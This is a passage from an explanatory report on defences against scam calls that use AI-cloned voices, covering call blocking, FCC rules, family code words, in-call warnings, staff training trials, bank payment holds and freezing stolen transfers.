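Blocking can also affect honest callers. Elisa's *Scam calls damage trust in Finnish phone numbers* acknowledges that legitimate calls may show as unknown, for example when a company uses a Finnish number with a foreign internet phone service. The big UK phone companies block about 1% of all calls, and nobody outside those companies knows how many of the blocked calls are genuine. BT reported very few complaints about wrongly blocked calls, though callers may not know whom to blame when a call fails. In the United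 States, a company that relays calls for deaf people told the FCC that its users' calls may get a C rating and then be blocked or marked as spam.

### Rules for AI voices

In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the US law on robocalls, so a company generally needs a person's consent before phoning them with an AI voice, just as it does for a recording. The ruling makes it easier to penalise callers who break the law and gives honest companies a clear rule.

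Nobody seems to have measured the ruling's effect on fraud, and there is little reason to expect a large one, since a consent rule won't deter someone who is already committing fraud. About a year after the ruling, Hiya's software still detected AI audio in a quarter of the analysed calls to its US trap. Without an earlier measurement, we can't tell whether the ruling reduced that share.

Voice-cloning companies could check that the person in a recording has agreed to have their voice cloned, for example by asking them to read out a randomly chosen sentence. Consumer Reports, a US product-testing organisation, found in 2025 that most of the services it tried had no effective check like this. Better checks would stop casual misuse, but not a criminal who trains a model on a laptop, which NCC Group's consultants have shown is possible.

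### Calling back and code words

Someone who gets a suspicious call from a person claiming to be a relative can hang up and phone the relative on the number they already have. This works because a call to the relative's real number normally reaches the relative, even if the fraudster faked that number on the incoming call.

Calling back depends on the victim, and fraudsters discourage it by insisting on secrecy and urgency and saying that the police have taken the grandson's phone. He may also not answer, which a frightened grandmother could take as proof that he is in jail. Calling another relative solves part of this problem, as it did for Gary Schildhorn, who phoned his daughter-in-law first.

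Relatives can ask for a family code word during the call, without having to reach anyone else. But a grandson who really has crashed his car may have forgotten a word he agreed to three years ago, and a fraudster can claim to have forgotten it too. Relatives would have to decide beforehand what to do when the caller doesn't know the word, and the safest rule is to hang up and call back.

No published trial seems to have tested family code words or advice to call back. The evidence consists of individual cases of people who escaped the fraud and the opinions of people in small experiments. A trial would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could randomly assign half of a group of consenting families to choose a word, wait six months, and then phone an older member of each family in a relative's cloned voice. The main result would be how many people asked for the word, which may well be far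 fewer than could remember it.

Companies can require staff to call back, rather than rely on the judgement of someone who may be frightened. A help desk can refuse to reset any password until it has phoned the employee on the number in its records, and a finance department can make the same check before it pays a new account. The rule has to apply to the chief executive as well, because a caller who has cloned a senior person's voice could exploit an exception for senior people.

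### Warnings during the call

Software that judges the conversation can warn the victim while the fraudster is still talking. To test whether such warnings make people more suspicious, Kim and colleagues divided 98 people into three groups of nearly equal size and played them a scam call in which the caller posed as a prosecutor. One group got no warning, and another got a single warning when the caller asked for financial information. The third saw the software's prediction of what the caller would say next at every stage of the call. Participants rated how suspicious they were as the call went on.

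| Stage of the call | No warning | Single warning | Prediction at every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller introduces an invented case | 5.07 | 5.40 | 5.63 |
| Caller explains the victim's supposed involvement | 4.80 | 4.77 | 5.60 |
| Caller sets up a recorded "investigation" | 4.13 | 3.87 | 4.63 |
| Caller asks for financial information | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| Caller announces a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

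Suspicion differed significantly between the groups only at the last two stages (p = 0.039 and 0.024). The table gives little support for Kim and colleagues' conclusion that repeated predictions work better than a single warning. At those stages, average suspicion was only 0.27 and 0.10 points higher with repeated predictions than with a single warning, while individual answers typically varied by 1.5 to 2 points around each average. The significant differences mostly reflect the gap between the two warned groups and the group with no warning.

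The researchers also report that a single warning had no significant effect overall, but that comparison covers the whole call, including three stages before the warning appeared. After it appeared, the warned group was 0.77 and then 1.20 points more suspicious than the group without one. One well-timed warning may therefore be almost as effective as repeated warnings, and would interrupt people less.

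The evidence is weak for either version. Neither result would remain significant after a correction for testing five stages separately. The researchers had told everyone that the caller might be a scammer, so people were suspicious from the start, and nobody could lose money. Greater suspicion also may not stop a payment, since a victim can have doubts and still pay in case the story is true.

A fraudster can prepare the victim for the warning too. Kim and colleagues note that a fake prosecutor might answer a warning with legal threats and forged court documents. The app in their design transcribes the call, with the user's permission, and shows messages on the screen, where someone holding the phone to their ear would not see them. People will also learn to ignore warnings if most are false, as they would be for software that looked only for cloned voices.

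### Training

Companies have taught staff to recognise phishing emails for years, but large trials have found almost no benefit. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) randomly assigned 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm to watch videos and take a quiz, to watch the same videos and then practise on sample emails, or to a control group that got no training until the study was over. Within three months of the training, each person received one simulated phishing email.

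Neither kind of training significantly changed how many people clicked (p = 0.450) or reported the email (p = 0.417). The control group was small because the firm had to train most of its staff to meet legal requirements, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. But the estimated effects were also negligible.

The quality of the fake email affected click rates far more than training did. Employees clicked on 7% of the fakes that were easy to spot and 15% of the hard ones, which had few visible errors and resembled the messages they normally received. An attacker who does better research can therefore raise the click rate by more than training lowers it.

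Earlier trials had similar results. Lain and colleagues ran an experiment with more than 14,000 employees and later a smaller one. Rozema and Davis summarise the result as no improvement in security. They also cite a 2025 trial with more than 19,500 healthcare employees that found very little effect.

Email training might still differ from training for phone calls. A caller can press for an answer, while an email can wait, so staff on the phone need a response they can give without thinking. In a test of the AI caller ViKing, volunteers revealed fewer secrets when their instructions listed what counted as sensitive. But they had read those instructions shortly before the calls, which is more like having a rule on the help desk's screen than taking an annual course.

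Reporting seems more promising. Rozema and Davis found that in 36% to 55% of the combinations of email and training group, somebody reported the email before anybody clicked on it. Training made no significant difference to this. A company that acts on the first report can protect everyone else. The same could work for help desk calls if staff can warn colleagues within minutes that someone is posing as an employee.

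Lessons for the public have done somewhat better. Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2022) found in randomised experiments that short online lessons on investment fraud made people less willing to put money into fraudulent offers. The effect faded over the following months, but a reminder helped to preserve it. The experiments used hypothetical investments, not phone calls imitating a relative in distress. If the effect of lessons about distress scams fades as fast, a yearly leaflet would leave people unprotected for much of the year, and short, frequent reminders would make more sense.

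### Stopping the payment

A bank doesn't hear the call, but it can see, for example, that a customer of 80 who has never paid more than £500 to a new account now wants to send £9,000 to one that opened last week. Those signs are the same however good the cloned voice is, and would be the same if the fraudster had used an actor or a text message. Measures at the payment stage therefore also cover every other kind of impersonation, so they can save more than they cost even if cloned voices turn out to be rare.

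Bank staff are the last people who can talk to a victim before cash leaves the bank. AARP's BankSafe course teaches them to recognise signs of exploitation. In a six-month evaluation by Virginia Tech, trained staff saved customers about 16 times as much money as an untrained comparison group. Training may have made staff better at recording cases, which would inflate that figure, but probably not enough to explain the whole difference. UK banks run a scheme in which staff who suspect a scam notify the police.

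The difference in task may explain the sharp contrast with phishing training. An employee who opens a phishing email has to spot a deception aimed at them, while a bank teller is a calm outsider who has seen similar withdrawals before. Fraudsters know this and often tell victims to say the money is for building work or a car.

Holding a suspicious payment gives the victim time to discover the fraud. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to delay a payment for up to 72 hours when they have good reason to suspect fraud. By comparison, Schildhorn's callers gave him two hours. Distress scams are especially vulnerable to delay because the victim can discover the fraud by speaking to the real relative.

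There is little evidence for holds alone, because banks introduce them together with other controls. The UK firm whose losses were about half its forecast made several changes at once, so nobody can tell how much its holds contributed.

The cost falls on genuine customers. Suppose, as an illustration, that one in 1,000 large payments to a new account is a scam, and a bank that holds 1% of these payments catches half of the scams. Out of 100,000 payments:

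payments held = 100,000 × 1% = 1,000

scams caught = 100 × 50% = 50

genuine payments held for each scam caught = 950 ÷ 50 = 19

Scams that use calls or texts cause an average loss of about £4,000, based on UK figures cited by Ofcom. At that average, delaying payments would prevent about £210 of fraud for each genuine payment delayed. Most people would accept a day's wait on those terms, but someone buying a house that afternoon would not. The trade-off gets worse quickly as payments get smaller, because the scams cost less but the delay is just as annoying.

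UK banks also check whether the name a customer types matches the name on the receiving account. This exposes a fraudster who claims to be the tax office but uses an account in a stranger's name. It does less against a distress scam, where the "lawyer" can use the account holder's name. Customers may also dismiss a mismatch if the caller has told them to expect one.

Some US brokerage firms ask customers to name a trusted contact whom the firm may call if it suspects exploitation. Such a call breaks the secrecy that distress scams depend on, and the contact is often the relative being impersonated or that relative's parent. But the contact may be unreachable, or may be the person exploiting the customer. Neither name checks nor trusted contacts appear to have been tested in a randomised trial.

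### Freezing the money

After a victim transfers money, the receiving bank can still freeze it if it is in the recipient's account. In 2025 the FBI handled cases in which criminals tried to steal about $1.2 billion through fraudulent transfers, and banks froze about $679 million, or 57%. These figures are much stronger evidence than a survey or laboratory test because they count real money.

A typical victim's chance of getting their money back is probably lower than 57%, the share of the $1.2 billion that was frozen. That $1.2 billion is about 6% of all the losses reported to the FBI that year. The agency handles cases in which there is still something to freeze, so victims who report late or pay in cryptocurrency are probably underrepresented. The $679 million frozen is about 3% of all reported losses, and a frozen transfer must go through further steps before the victim gets it back.

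Acting quickly therefore matters more than almost anything else a victim does after paying. People deceived by a relative's cloned voice usually discover the fraud soon, which helps them. But many have handed cash to a courier, which a bank cannot freeze.
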